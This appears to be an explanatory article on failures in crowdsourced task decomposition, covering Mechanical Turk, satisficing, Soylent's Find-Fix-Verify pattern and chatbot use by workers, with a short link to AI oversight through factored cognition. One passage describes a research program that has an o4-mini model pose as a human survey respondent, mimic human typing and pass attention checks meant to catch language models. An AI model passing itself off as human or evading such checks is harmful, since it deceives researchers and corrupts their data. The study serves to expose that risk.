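# Human Worker Failures in Crowdsourced Task Decomposition

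## How work is split among crowd workers, and where it can fail

Crowdsourced task decomposition is a method for getting a large job done by splitting it into small tasks, offering each task to strangers over the internet, and combining their answers. Researchers have used this method to shorten documents with Soylent, a word-processor add-in, and to write short articles with CrowdForge, a system in which workers also plan the article.

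Splitting work into small pieces for many people is older than the internet. In the MIT doctoral thesis *Programming with Human Computation*, Little (2011) cites the Mathematical Tables Project, which an American government agency started in 1938. For ten years its staff calculated by hand, under a scheme that divided the labour into small chunks and caught errors. The web made this kind of work faster and opened it to more people. By 2011 anyone could pay a hundred strangers a cent each to name their favourite colour, and expect the answers within a day.

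Little had several reasons to think larger jobs could be handled the same way. Different people notice different mistakes, so many readers may catch more errors than one reader who spends the same total time. The average of many guesses is often better than any single guess, as long as the guessers work independently and share no bias. Specialisation might also improve writing and analysis as it improved factory work. But he acknowledged that society may already have found the right size of task to give a person, and that most knowledge work may be "too interconnected" to cut into small pieces.

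### Amazon Mechanical Turk

Workers in most of the early research came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that Amazon launched in 2005. At its peak it connected more than 500,000 people with paid tasks, according to TechRadar's *AWS is shutting down Mechanical Turk* (2026). The site has since closed. It stopped taking work on 30 September 2026, and Amazon gave customers until 30 October to settle what they owed.

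On Mechanical Turk, requesters posted small jobs that Amazon called Human Intelligence Tasks, or HITs. A requester could be a person, a company or a program acting for one. Workers browsed the list and picked a HIT. Amazon warned requesters that workers would skip a task if the pay looked too low for the effort. Amazon explained in its guide for requesters that when a worker accepted a HIT, Mechanical Turk created an "assignment" that belonged to that worker alone. One HIT could have several assignments, each for a different worker, so a requester could easily pay five workers to do the same task and compare their answers.

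Workers received piece-rate pay, a fixed price per task, which Little says was usually 1 to 10 cents. A worker who finished in half the time therefore earned twice as much per hour, provided the requester accepted the result. *The Future of Crowd Work* (Kittur, Nickerson and colleagues, 2013) cites estimates that average earnings were about $2 an hour. It compares the arrangement to piecework in manufacturing, which can tempt people to game the system.

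Requesters could respond to gaming by rejecting the work. According to Amazon's *Approving and rejecting work*, workers were paid only after the requester approved the work or a time limit ran out, and Amazon told workers that it took no part in the decision. Rejection was a weak way to discipline workers. Kittur and colleagues point out that requesters could not watch people work and could hardly impose a lasting penalty on somebody who was free to leave. Workers had little protection either, since a requester who refused to pay for good work faced few consequences.

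Requesters also had little control over who did their tasks. In one of Little's experiments, 31% of the 94 participants did 69% of the tasks, and the rest did one or a few and left. A requester who posted the second step of a job some hours after the first could easily get a worker who had never seen the first step. In later years, requesters could not be certain that a person had done the work. TechRadar cites a 2023 study that put the share of workers who relied on AI for their tasks at 46%. Little's experiments took place more than a decade earlier, so people made the errors in them.

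### A job in four stages

One example of decomposition is a system that Little built during an internship at Xerox. It turned scanned medical forms, filled in by hand, into a spreadsheet with one row per form and one column per field.

Workers first divided the form into fields themselves. They looked at a blank copy and drew rectangles where handwriting would appear. Each worker saw the rectangles on which earlier workers had agreed, because otherwise most people would have marked only the upper left of the page. Other workers then gave each rectangle a label, which became the column heading. Finally, workers saw one field of one form at a time, with its label as a hint, and typed what was written there.

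Checking usually means asking more than one person. *TurKit*, a toolkit that Little, Chilton and colleagues describe for writing programs of this sort, has a voting function that collects three votes. If they disagree, it requests more, one at a time, until some option has three. To combine the answers, the program only has to write each accepted transcription into its cell.

Little deliberately limited what each worker could see because the forms held private information. He reasoned that a stranger who read "HIV" in one field would do less harm without the patient's name beside it. He did not test whether this protected anyone.

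### Three places of failure

If one cell of the finished spreadsheet is wrong, the job could have failed at any of three points, and each needs a different fix.

The worker may give a wrong answer even though the handwriting is legible and the label is clear, because they hurried or mistook a 7 for a 1. Another worker shown the same field would probably have got it right.

The worker may also have lacked context, the information about the whole job that comes with a subtask. For example, a scrawl could be either of two drug names, and the worker never saw the field containing the diagnosis that would settle which one it is. Careful workers make this kind of mistake as often as careless ones. Little and colleagues treat context as a separate design problem, in which the programmer has to work out what information to pass from one worker to the next.

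The split itself may also be wrong. For example, nobody may have drawn a rectangle over the margin where doctors scribble corrections, or one rectangle may have cut a date in half. The spreadsheet will then be wrong even if every transcriber does a perfect job. This kind of failure occurs when correct answers to the subtasks, combined as planned, do not give a correct answer to the original question. Kittur and colleagues explain that it is hard to avoid in complex work because some parts depend on others, as an article's sections depend on its structure. The planner may also be unable to list every subtask in advance because the subtasks change as the work goes on.

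To find out whether a failure came from a bad answer, missing context or a bad split, a requester can give the same subtask to a careful person. If the answer improves, the original worker's answer was bad. If it improves only when that person sees the rest of the job, the subtask lacked context. If every part is right and the whole is still wrong, the job was split badly. Voting works well against bad answers, but it does little for missing context, because all the voters see the same limited information, and nothing for a bad split.

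A failure can fit more than one category. When a worker misreads vague instructions, the answer is bad, but the instructions also failed to convey what the requester wanted. Requesters and workers tended to blame each other for such errors. In a survey of about a hundred workers by Kittur and colleagues, one said, "Too often the job itself is badly designed."

### The arithmetic of many steps

Small error rates matter more as the number of steps grows. Suppose a requester splits a job into six parts and splits each part into six again, which gives 36 tasks at the bottom of the tree. Suppose too that the whole comes out right only if all 36 answers are right, and that each is right with probability *p*, whatever happens to the others. The chance of success is then *p* multiplied by itself 36 times:

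P(whole is right) = *p*³⁶

If each worker is right 90% of the time, the chance of getting the whole right is about 2%. If each is right 99% of the time, it is about 70%. For a 90% chance, each worker would need to be right about 99.7% of the time. Few people are that accurate on dull tasks that pay a few cents each.

Real systems failed less often than 98 times in 100 because the formula's two assumptions are usually too harsh. The first is that every answer is essential. If the 36 tasks are 36 cells in a spreadsheet, 90% reliability gives a sheet with three or four wrong cells, which may be perfectly usable. Little opens his thesis with a nearly illegible handwritten note that workers deciphered by guessing and voting. They got 90% of the words right, which he rightly counts as a success. He also claims that no single worker can do much harm to a job split into many pieces. This is true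 of a note or a spreadsheet, where a mistake affects only one piece, but much less true of a long calculation or a computer program, where one wrong line can spoil the result.

The formula's other harsh assumption is that each task gets a single attempt. If each task has two possible answers and voters err independently, workers who are right 90% of the time produce a correct vote about 99.1% of the time under the voting rule from *TurKit*. The chance that all 36 tasks come out right then rises from 2% to 73%, but the requester pays for about 120 answers instead of 36. A requester who knows which tasks are hard can do it more cheaply. If workers are right 99.9% of the time on 30 of the tasks and 90% of the time on the other six, the whole job succeeds about 52% of the time without voting. Voting on only those six tasks raises this to about 92%, for roughly 14 extra answers. Little considers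 being able to add redundancy only where a job needs it one of the main benefits of splitting work.

When several workers do the same task, the quality of the result depends on the rule for combining their answers. In an experiment with blurred text, Little had sixteen workers transcribe each passage and kept the most common guess for each word, breaking ties at random. In one passage, "Aeroplane" beat "entertaining" in a random tie-break, although one worker had read the word correctly. Workers who could not see each other's guesses scored 62% on average under this rule. A rule that always picked a correct guess when there was one would have scored 76%, so the combining step discarded correct guesses for a fair number of words.

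The formula is too optimistic because it assumes the steps are independent, and in many workflows a later worker builds on what an earlier one wrote. Kittur and colleagues warn that even well-meant contributions can introduce errors, which grow as they pass through the crowd. This happened in a second version of the blurred-text experiment, where each worker saw the previous worker's guesses. Early workers misread a passage that began "Please do not touch anything in this house", and it became "Please do ask about anything you need". The wrong version was fairly plausible, so later workers were reluctant to change it, and after sixteen workers only 30% of the words were right. Several people who saw no earlier guesses read the same passage almost perfectly.

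This was one of twelve passages. Across all twelve, workers who saw earlier guesses scored 65% and those who did not scored 62%, a difference well within chance. Passing work along can help or hurt, and an average hides the cases where it goes badly wrong. Little proposes running several chains in parallel and continuing only the best, so that one unlucky start does not decide the outcome.

### Factored cognition

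Researchers who work on the oversight of AI systems took up the same questions. Oversight means that people can tell whether a system's output is right, which is difficult when the output is too long or too technical for any one person to judge. One possible solution is to break the judging, or the thinking behind it, into pieces small enough for a person to handle reliably, then combine the small answers into the large one. Solving a hard problem this way, through many small contributions by people who each see little of it, is called factored cognition. It works only if the contributions add up to a reliable answer, so it has to overcome both the arithmetic above and Little's worry that some thinking is too interconnected to divide.

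Ought is a research organisation that set out to test the idea. Its *Foundations* describes the long-term goal as understanding how far hard cognitive tasks can be solved piecemeal, and what infrastructure and strategies make that possible. Ought planned to automate the work eventually, using people's decompositions as training data for machine learning. It started with people because they were available. The two web apps in which it ran its experiments had no automation, but they let it collect evidence while it developed more ambitious software. Instead of hiring crowd workers, Ought used volunteers who wanted the experiments to work, many of them from AI research organisations. This removes most of the motive for careless answers, which makes it easier to see how much of the trouble comes from missing context and badly split tasks.

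## Workers who do too little or too much, and the Find-Fix-Verify pattern

Ought's volunteers had little reason to be careless, but a requester on a paid market cannot count on careful work. Some workers do only enough to get paid, and a few do far more than the requester wanted. Either kind can spoil an edited document. Soylent's designers tried to control both by splitting each edit into three stages, which they called Find-Fix-Verify.

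### Satisficing

Satisficing means stopping at an answer that is good enough instead of looking for the best one. The word comes from Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who won the 1978 Nobel Prize in economics. According to Econlib's *Herbert Alexander Simon*, he rejected mainstream economists' picture of people as rapid calculators of costs and benefits, because information about alternatives is costly and nobody can know the consequences of many decisions. He argued that people instead do as well as they think possible, often with the help of rules of thumb. Satisficing in this sense is not a fault, since buying the first decent kettle in a shop, for example, saves the time it would take to compare the rest.

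Satisficing becomes a fault when one person chooses the answer and another depends on it. Krosnick, a psychologist who applied Simon's idea to opinion surveys, described the problem in a 1999 review. To answer a question well, a respondent works out what it means, searches memory for relevant information, combines that information into a judgement, and picks the response that fits the judgement best. In weak satisficing, the respondent goes through all four steps carelessly. In strong satisficing, the respondent skips the search and the judgement and picks something that will look reasonable. Typical shortcuts are to take the first acceptable option in a list, agree with whatever the question asserts, choose the middle of the scale, say "don't know", or pick at random.

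Krosnick argues that people are more likely to satisfice when a task is hard, when they are less able to do it, and when they have little motivation to do it well. Motivation depends partly on whether they care about the topic and think the results will be useful. Crowd workers usually don't know who the requester is or what the answers are for, so they have little motivation besides money.

Piece-rate pay then encourages workers to do too little, because it rewards speed. A worker who hurries loses out only if the requester notices, and on many tasks checking the work takes nearly as long as doing it. So a worker who wants to earn a reasonable wage has to guess how closely the requester will check and do just enough to pass.

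### Questions with checkable answers

Kittur, Chi and Suh (2008), in *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk*, measured how often workers satisficed and how much of this a redesigned task could prevent. They paid workers 5 cents to rate a Wikipedia article on seven-point scales for qualities such as accuracy, neutrality and structure. Experienced Wikipedia administrators had already rated the same versions of all 14 articles used. Each worker also had to suggest improvements to the article, mainly so the researchers could tell whether the worker had read it.

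Of the 210 comments, 102 were useless. Some workers wrote "None", some wrote only that the article was well written, and one gave the same advice about adding pictures for every article. Workers finished 64 of the ratings in under a minute, probably too little time to read the article. Of the 210 responses, 123 (59%) looked suspect for at least one of these reasons. The workers' ratings agreed only loosely with the administrators', with a correlation of 0.50 that could be due to chance with so few articles.

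However, eight of the 58 workers produced 90 of the 123 suspect responses, and most workers were fairly honest. Piece-rate pay makes this imbalance likely because workers who skip the reading have time for many more tasks. The researchers refused to pay for invalid answers, but they still had to find them.

In a second experiment they kept the price and the articles but changed the questions. Before rating the article, each worker had to say how many references, images and sections it had, and supply four to six keywords that summarised it. A requester can check the counts exactly and the keywords at a glance. They aimed to make faking a believable answer as much work as giving an honest one. Counting the references and thinking of keywords also taught workers enough about the article to rate it.

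After the redesign, useless comments fell from 49% to 2.5%, and the share of responses in under a minute fell from 30.5% to 6.5%. Median time on the task rose from 1 minute 30 seconds to 4 minutes 6 seconds. At 5 cents a task, the typical worker's hourly pay fell from $2 to about 73 cents. The redesign got better work by making workers do more on each task for the same money, and they responded by doing fewer tasks each, 2.2 on average instead of 3.6.

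The fall in useless comments is much too large to be chance, but it is hard to say which change caused it. The checkable questions made workers read the article and also signaled that somebody would look at their answers. Kittur and colleagues mention both possibilities but did not separate them. The final comment question also changed, asking workers to explain their rating instead of suggesting improvements, which may be easier to answer sensibly. The correlation with the administrators rose from 0.50 to 0.66, but 14 articles are too few to show that this was a real improvement.

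### Whether better pay helps

Raising pay, an obvious alternative, got Mason and Watts more work but not better work when they tested it on Mechanical Turk in 2009. They attributed this to anchoring, the tendency to judge a number against the first one seen. Workers who earned more per task also thought the task was worth more, so they felt no better paid than workers who earned less and tried no harder. However, workers did better work for less money under a quota, which pays for finishing a whole set of items, than under an equivalent piece rate.

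Bonuses for good work have a similar problem. *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (2013) reports two experiments in which the size of the bonus alone changed neither quality nor effort. But when the bonus changed between two tasks of the same kind, workers whose bonus rose tried harder and did better on the second task, and workers whose bonus fell did worse. This fits the anchoring explanation, because the first bonus sets workers' expectations.

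For a requester, this means that paying more mostly gets the work done faster. The Soylent paper reports the same experience, in which lower pay slowed the later stages of a job but did not make the results worse. Pay may still affect quality in other kinds of work, since these tasks were short and paid very little. A worker who earned a proper salary and could lose it might behave quite differently.

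### The Lazy Turker and the Eager Beaver

Counting references works as a check because an article has a fixed number of them, but a paragraph that needs editing has no single right answer, and a requester who knew the answer would not need the worker. In *Soylent* (2010), Bernstein, Little and colleagues faced this problem when they built a Microsoft Word add-in that sends a writer's text to Mechanical Turk. Its Shortn feature trims text to around 85% of its length, and Crowdproof proofreads. While developing these features, they worked with 8,809 workers on 2,256 tasks.

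*Soylent: A Word Processor with a Crowd Inside* describes two kinds of worker at opposite extremes of effort. The Lazy Turker does as little as possible to get paid. In one example, workers had to proofread a paragraph from a school essay on *Of Mice and Men* that had mistakes in almost every sentence, including "for a theme to be pervasive is must be present". One worker's only correction was to add a missing letter to "comradeship". That was the only word a browser's spell checker would have underlined, so the worker may not have read the rest.

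The Eager Beaver does too much. One worker, asked to reword a phrase in the same essay, replaced "dominant" with a list of ten adjectives, starting with "principal" and ending with "critical". Any one of them might have helped, but the list made the sentence ungrammatical and left the writer to choose. Other Eager Beavers left comments in the document or changed its formatting.

Bernstein and colleagues think both kinds of worker want to show that they have done the task. When the instructions do not say what a finished job looks like, the Lazy Turker makes whatever change will count as evidence, and the Eager Beaver makes too many changes. If that is right, clearer instructions should help with both. But only the Lazy Turker is satisficing, so a check for signs of haste, such as a very short time on the task, will not catch the Eager Beaver, who is trying hard.

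Both kinds of workers, and ordinary careful ones, also introduced errors. Workers cut the novel's title to *Of Mice*, replaced one grammar mistake with another, and changed the text to call the book a film. Bernstein and colleagues point out that these errors get worse if one worker's output becomes another's input, which is how Little's readers came to confidently mistranscribe blurred text.

As a rule of thumb, they estimate that roughly 30% of results are poor in open-ended tasks, where workers edit text freely instead of choosing among fixed answers. Two of their later measurements were close to this. About 29% of shortening suggestions were ungrammatical, and workers made some error in 29% of the jobs that students and office staff described in their own words. In proofreading the figure was 45%. The rule is a fair starting guess, but the rate depends on the task.

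### Find, Fix and Verify

A requester could simply give one worker a whole paragraph and ask for a better version. At a 30% failure rate, a document of ten paragraphs would then contain about three bad ones, and the writer would not know which. Find-Fix-Verify gives each paragraph to three separate groups instead. Shortn works like this:

1. Find. Ten workers each mark at least one phrase or sentence that could be shorter. The program keeps any stretch of text, called a patch, that at least 20% of them marked, so two workers out of ten are enough.
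2. Fix. Five workers see the patch highlighted inside its paragraph and rewrite it. They can read the whole paragraph but can edit only the text around the patch. They also vote on whether the writer could delete the patch entirely.
3. Verify. Five new workers see all the rewrites in random order, with the changes marked. Each picks out at least one rewrite with spelling, grammar or style problems and at least one that changes the meaning. The program discards any rewrite that a majority rejects.

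Crowdproof uses the same stages, but its verifiers vote for the best correction because a proofreader needs one default answer, while Shortn needs many alternatives of different lengths. The program also moves on after 15 minutes if at least six finders, or three fixers or verifiers, have responded, so that a job doesn't wait indefinitely for workers who never come.

In the Find stage, a lazy worker who looks only at the start of a paragraph, or only at the easiest problem, does no harm if others read further. The stage also screens out odd opinions, because a phrase that bothers only one reader is dropped. However, it misses problems that are hard to see. If only one worker in ten would notice a fault, the chance that at least two out of ten mark it is about 26%. If three in ten would notice it, the chance is about 85% with ten workers but only about 58% with six.

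Workers in the Fix stage cannot choose what to work on, so a lazy worker cannot pick an easier error and an eager one cannot rewrite the neighbouring sentences. Collecting several rewrites also makes it likely that at least one is usable. If 30% of rewrites are bad and the mistakes are independent, the chance that three workers all fail is under 3%.

The Verify step catches errors that fixers introduce. The program bars fixers from verifying so that nobody can vote for their own rewrite. Showing the rewrites in random order also matters. Krosnick explains that people choosing from a written list tend to favour options near the top, because they can stop reading once they find one that seems reasonable. In a fixed order, lazy verifiers would tend to vote for whichever rewrite came first.

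Bernstein and colleagues give two reasons for having different workers find and fix errors, even though it would be cheaper to have one person do both. First, lazy workers would always fix the easiest error, so ten of them might correct the same misspelling and leave everything else. Second, the results would be difficult to combine. If ten workers each return an edited paragraph, a program cannot easily tell which of their changes are competing answers to the same problem. When all five fixers work on one known patch, their rewrites are alternatives for the same text, and the writer can choose from them in a menu. These arguments are plausible, but Bernstein and colleagues did not test them by comparing Find-Fix-Verify with a version in which the same workers found and fixed the errors.

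The pattern also limits what good workers can do. A skilled editor might see that the whole paragraph needs restructuring, but no stage allows that. Workers fix small faults in sentences, and the writer is still responsible for the argument.

### How well Shortn and Crowdproof worked

Bernstein and colleagues ran Shortn on five texts, ranging from a rambling email to a dense technical paper. It cut them to between 78% and 90% of their original length. An average paragraph cost $1.41, which paid for about 26 separate pieces of work. The work typically took two minutes in total, but waiting for workers to accept the tasks took about another 18 minutes.

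They then checked all 126 suggested rewrites for grammar, and compared their own verdicts with those of the verifiers.

| Rewrites in Shortn | Kept by verifiers | Removed by verifiers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical | 74 | 15 | 89 |
| Ungrammatical | 18 | 19 | 37 |
| Total | 92 | 34 | 126 |

The Verify stage reduced the share of ungrammatical rewrites from 29% to about 20% (18 of the remaining 92). The verifiers missed about half of the ungrammatical rewrites, and 15 of the 34 rewrites they removed were grammatical. Bernstein and colleagues report an error rate of 26.1% for this stage, or 33 wrong decisions out of 137. The 137 seems to be a mistake, because there were 126 rewrites in total, and 33 out of 126 is 26%, while 33 out of 137 is 24%.

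Verify made 33 mistakes, compared with the 37 that would have resulted from accepting every rewrite without checking. Five extra workers per patch therefore barely reduced the number of mistakes, but some of the mistakes were now rejections of good rewrites instead of acceptances of bad ones. A bad rewrite that gets through can end up in the writer's document, while losing a good one only leaves the writer with one fewer option among several. Whether that difference is worth 38 cents a paragraph, a bit over a quarter of the total price, depends on how much the writer minds errors.

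The figures may understate the verifiers' accuracy. Bernstein and colleagues counted only grammar, but verifiers also had to reject rewrites that changed the meaning, so some of the 15 grammatical rewrites may have deserved removal. The instructions may also have caused false alarms, because each verifier had to flag at least one rewrite for language and one for meaning, even if all of them were fine.

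Some of Shortn's errors came from the way the workflow split the job. When fixers voted to delete a patch, nobody could smooth over the gap, so deletions often left a sentence with the wrong punctuation or a missing capital. In the technical text, one group of workers cut a phrase in brackets, and another group, working on a different patch, cut the main phrase parallel to it. Either cut alone would have been fine, but the groups could not have known about each other's edits, so more careful workers would have done the same.

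To test Crowdproof, Bernstein and colleagues took five error-ridden texts and marked 49 mistakes in them. Workers caught 33 of these, or 67%, and fixed 29. Microsoft Word's grammar checker found 15. Together they found 40, since they tended to find different errors. The 67% is generous, because an error counted as caught if it fell anywhere inside a patch, whether or not a worker had noticed it.

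That explains the four errors that workers caught but did not fix. Each was in a patch with at least one other mistake, and the workers corrected the more obvious one and stopped. Find-Fix-Verify can direct lazy workers to a patch but cannot make them read all of it. Crowdproof also did badly when workers lacked knowledge. A student writing in English as a second language had written "GUI" (graphical user interface) instead of "GUIs", and workers who did not know the abbreviation could not see the error. Workers caught only five of the 12 mistakes in that student's paragraph.

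### Do workers check better than they write?

Bernstein and colleagues say that workers are better at vetting suggestions than at producing them. They first offer this as an anecdotal impression and later cite the Crowdproof results to support it. Of the 62 different corrections that fixers proposed, 28 were ungrammatical, yet the corrections that verifiers chose fixed 29 of 33 errors.

Crowdproof partly supports the claim, since nearly half of the verifiers' choices would have been ungrammatical if they had picked at random. But the 45% failure rate probably makes the fixers look worse than they were, because it counts each distinct correction once. Most grammar mistakes have one or two natural corrections and many possible wrong ones. If four fixers make the same right correction and one makes a wrong one, the count is one right and one wrong.

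The Shortn results suggest the opposite. Writers produced a bad rewrite 29% of the time, and panels of verifiers made the wrong call 26% of the time, even though the panels had the advantage of voting. If five people vote independently and the majority is right 74% of the time, each of them is right only about 63% of the time. By that estimate, a single verifier judging a rewrite was less reliable than a single worker writing one. The estimate is rough, because some panels had fewer than five members and the instructions forced some of the errors, but these results give little evidence that checking was more reliable than writing.

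The most likely reason for the difference is that the two features asked verifiers different questions. Crowdproof's verifiers had to choose the best of several corrections, which is easy if one is clearly right. Shortn's verifiers had to decide which rewrites were unacceptable, and a subtle grammar mistake is about as hard to see in somebody else's sentence as in one's own. The evidence therefore supports the claim that workers are good at picking a right answer when it is listed with worse ones, but it does not show that they can reliably judge a single answer. This explanation is untested, because the two features also dealt with different kinds of editing, and Bernstein and colleagues did not try both questions on the same texts.

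### Pasting in a chatbot's answer

Since late 2022, workers have been able to satisfice more easily by copying the task into a chatbot and pasting back the reply. This is close to what Krosnick calls strong satisficing, because the worker skips the thinking and returns something that looks reasonable, but the chatbot's answer may be good. A Lazy Turker with a chatbot would probably have corrected most of the *Of Mice and Men* paragraph.

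This undermines the advice that came out of the 2008 experiments. Kittur and colleagues wanted a fake answer to take as much effort as a real one, and asking for a count of references achieved that as long as workers had to do the counting themselves. A chatbot can count the references, suggest the keywords, rate the article and explain the rating in a few seconds. They also looked for very short completion times and the same comment repeated under several articles, but a worker can wait before submitting, and a chatbot can write a new comment each time.

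Workers quickly began using language models. Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West estimated in 2023 that between 33% and 46% of Mechanical Turk workers used one when asked to summarise research abstracts. TechRadar's figure of 46% is the top of that range. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) cites a 2024 sample from Prolific, a research recruitment website, in which 34.3% of respondents said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. The true share could be higher, since some may not have admitted it. Prolific advertises its participants as "100% human", but *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes that promise as under growing threat.

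A person who pastes in an answer is still there to read the question. To test whether a program could replace the person entirely, Westwood, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, built one that completes whole surveys using o4-mini, a small OpenAI model. One part of the program extracts the questions from each page. The other gives the model an invented person to play, with an age, income, education and home state, and a record of the answers so far. The program then waits as long as such a person would take to read the page, moves the mouse as a person would, and types its answers one key at a time with occasional typos.

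The program passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks, which are questions meant to catch people who are not reading. One question told humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, and the program typed 17 every time. It also matched its answers to the person it was playing, scoring 95.5% on a test of American state capitals as someone with a postgraduate degree and 30% as someone who had not finished school. Westwood found some weaknesses. The program's overall score of 75% on the capitals was too high for ordinary respondents, and it refused to agree with two items on a scale measuring a taste for chaos, probably because of the model's safety training. He corrected the refusals with a small change to the instructions, but his reported results do not include that change.

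Westwood showed that AI fraud in surveys is possible, but he did not send his program into a commercial panel, and he acknowledges that there is no precise measure of how often such fraud happens. Gordon, a researcher at Prolific, and colleagues checked about 4,800 survey responses from 12 companies and found that fewer than 1% contained text that a person probably had not written, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*. The figure was about 16% among 400 responses from Mechanical Turk. Those responses were inconsistent and showed little understanding of the questions, whereas real chatbots given the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. Gordon therefore suspects old-fashioned scripts rather than chatbots.

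Westwood criticises the study because Prolific paid for it, built the detector and has not let outsiders test it. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that he overstates the danger and lumps different risks together, but they are not independent, because Gordon is one of them and another had previously advised Prolific. In Prolific's own trial, the detector recognised all 125 surveys completed entirely by chatbots and wrongly flagged none of the 124 completed by people. A trial of that size cannot rule out a false-alarm rate of around 2%, so the few suspicious responses on most sites could all be from people. A bigger limitation is that the trial did not measure the error rate for the more common case, in which a person does most of a survey and pastes in the one answer that requires writing. The 34% who admitted using AI on Prolific and the 1% that its detector flagged could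 therefore both be accurate.

People also remain a large part of the problem. Litman found that many suspected bots in online surveys were people abroad with little or no English who filled in surveys for money, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*. He also found Facebook posts in which people bought and sold Mechanical Turk worker IDs. Chatbots are very useful to such workers because they remove the poor English that used to give them away.

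### What this means for human baselines

Whether an answer pasted from a chatbot counts as a failure depends on what the requester wanted. A writer who uses Soylent wants a better paragraph and may not care who wrote it, although they would be paying several people for text they could have gotten from a chatbot directly. A researcher who pays for a human baseline needs to measure how well people do a task so that a model can be compared with them, and pasted answers don't provide that measurement.

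Some arithmetic shows how much. Suppose people get a task right 60% of the time and a model gets it right 90% of the time, a gap of 30 points. If a third of the supposed human answers came from that model, the baseline rises to 70% and the gap shrinks to 20 points. In general, if a fraction *f* of the answers come from the model,

measured gap = (1 − *f*) × true gap

The people in the study seem to perform better than people really do, so the model's advantage looks smaller. Bad scripts have the opposite effect. If a program that gets everything wrong submits 16% of the responses, a true human score of 60% shows up as about 50%. A baseline from an open recruitment site could be too high or too low, and the researcher may not be able to tell which.

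Workers who use chatbots also undermine comparisons between a crowd of people and a crowd of models. Find-Fix-Verify treats agreement between independent workers as a sign that they are right. Two finders who paste the same paragraph into the same chatbot are likely to mark similar phrases, and the Find stage needs only two workers out of ten to agree. The chatbot's opinion then passes as the agreement of a crowd, and everyone who used it shares any errors it makes. An experimenter testing whether human crowds make more varied mistakes than models would be comparing models with models.

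Westwood thinks researchers should reconsider relying on easy-to-join online samples. Gordon agrees that the situation could change quickly, but says it would be "extremely regressive" to return to only in-person studies, which usually draw on a narrower range of people. The trade-off is a little easier for a baseline on a specific task, because a few dozen supervised people may be enough. Supervision keeps workers from using a chatbot, but it also removes much of the temptation to hurry, so the results are weaker evidence of how paid strangers behave unsupervised. The best evidence of that still comes from experiments like those in 2008 and 2010, when workers had no chatbot to ask.

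## Misread instructions

A worker can try hard and still do the wrong job if they understand the instructions differently from the requester. Bernstein and colleagues ran into this problem with Soylent's third feature, the Human Macro, which lets writers ask the crowd for any change to a document in ordinary English. The researchers wrote the instructions for the other two features, Shortn and Crowdproof, but users write their own Human Macro requests and may never have given a job to strangers before.

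### How an instruction goes wrong

Some workers skim the instructions, a form of satisficing. They start work as soon as they think they know what the job is, so they miss anything the requester put further down.

Other workers read every word of the instructions but misinterpret them. *WingIt* (Manam and Quinn, 2018) gives examples from requests to look up facts on the web. One asks for the cost of attending a university without saying whether the student comes from the same state, so there are two correct answers and even a careful worker has to guess which one the requester wants. In Manam and Quinn's own experiment, workers asked to find the price of an iPhone answered in dollars if they were in the United States and in rupees if they were in India.

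A worker may also lack background that the requester took for granted. Another request on their list is for a city in Texas with an average temperature between 20 and 30 in May. A worker who knows that Texas is warm in May will assume Celsius, but one who doesn't cannot tell whether the range is in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Requesters easily overlook such gaps because they already know what answer they expect.

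Attention checks catch only the skimmers, and voting is as weak against a misreading that most workers share as it is against missing context.

### The Human Macro study

Bernstein and colleagues used five jobs to test whether ordinary writers could instruct the crowd. They recruited five computer science students and five administrative staff from their department and gave each person one job. Each person saw an example of the text before and after, with no description, so that they would word the request themselves. One of the researchers, who knew Mechanical Turk well, also wrote a request for every job. Each of the 15 requests went to five workers at between 5 and 40 cents.

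The researchers then marked whether each worker had understood the request and made an honest attempt, and whether the result was flawless. In the table, the first number in each cell is the percentage who understood and the second is the percentage of flawless results. The bottom row shows the plain average of each column.

| Job | Student's request | Staff member's request | Researcher's request |
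|---|---|---|---|
| Change a story to the present tense | 100 / 20 | 100 / 40 | 100 / 60 |
| Find a picture for a paragraph | 75 / 75 | 75 / 75 | 60 / 60 |
| Comment on a draft | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Look up three references | 75 / 75 | 100 / 100 | 66 / 40 |
| Complete a list of addresses | 82 / 82 | 98 / 96 | 91 / 68 |
| Average | 86 / 70 | 95 / 82 | 83 / 66 |

On average, 88% of workers understood the request, but only 70.8% of the results were flawless. The flawless rates in the table above average 73%, and Bernstein and colleagues do not explain the small difference. Out of every 100 results, about 12 were flawed because the worker misunderstood the request or made little effort, and about 17 were flawed even though the worker understood it.

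The picture job shows the misunderstandings best. It required a picture and proof that its owner had released it under a Creative Commons licence, which lets other people reuse it. Workers who misunderstood the request stopped reading once they learned that they needed a picture, and found one without the proof. Bernstein and colleagues say that requests with two requirements typically caused this kind of failure. The successful requests mentioned the licence in the title, where workers who skimmed would still see it. In this job the two numbers are equal in every column, so the workers who understood the request also carried it out correctly.

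In the verb-tense job, every worker understood the request, yet on average only 40% of the results were flawless. Some workers changed every verb but one. Clearer instructions would have helped these workers little, because the chance of a mistake grows with the number of edits, just as it does with the number of steps. A worker who gets each verb right 91% of the time gets all ten verbs in a paragraph right only 39% of the time.

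The researcher's requests did no better than those of people new to the system, and terse requests full of typos often worked. The study had only one request in each cell, which is too few to rank the writers, but its results don't suggest that knowing Mechanical Turk made anyone's instructions clearer.

### Why both sides are often at fault

A worker who ignores the licence is careless, but a requester makes this likely by mentioning it only halfway down the instructions. Either of them could have prevented the failure. *Prototype Tasks* (2017) argues more generally that requesters confuse even earnest workers with unclear designs, say too little about unusual cases and leave out examples.

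Gadiraju, Yang and Bozzon (2017), in *Clarity is a Worthwhile Quality*, asked 100 workers on the crowdsourcing market CrowdFlower what made tasks unclear. Workers complained of vague, inconsistent or blank instructions and missing examples. Some also complained that there were too many words, or that the English was too difficult or too broken. About half said that up to 30% of the tasks they had worked on were unclear, 37% said that 31% to 60% were, and 14% said that more than 60% were.

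Workers often complete tasks they find unclear. In the survey, 27% said they completed more than half of the unclear tasks they saw, and another 27% said they completed fewer than a tenth. Gadiraju and colleagues say workers take on unclear tasks because the market lacks better work. The requester then receives wrong answers with no sign that the worker was confused, takes them for cheating and refuses to pay. Workers who lose pay this way become less motivated, so the next requester gets worse work too. The survey supports the part of this account about workers, but it did not cover how requesters interpret bad answers.

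### Measuring clarity

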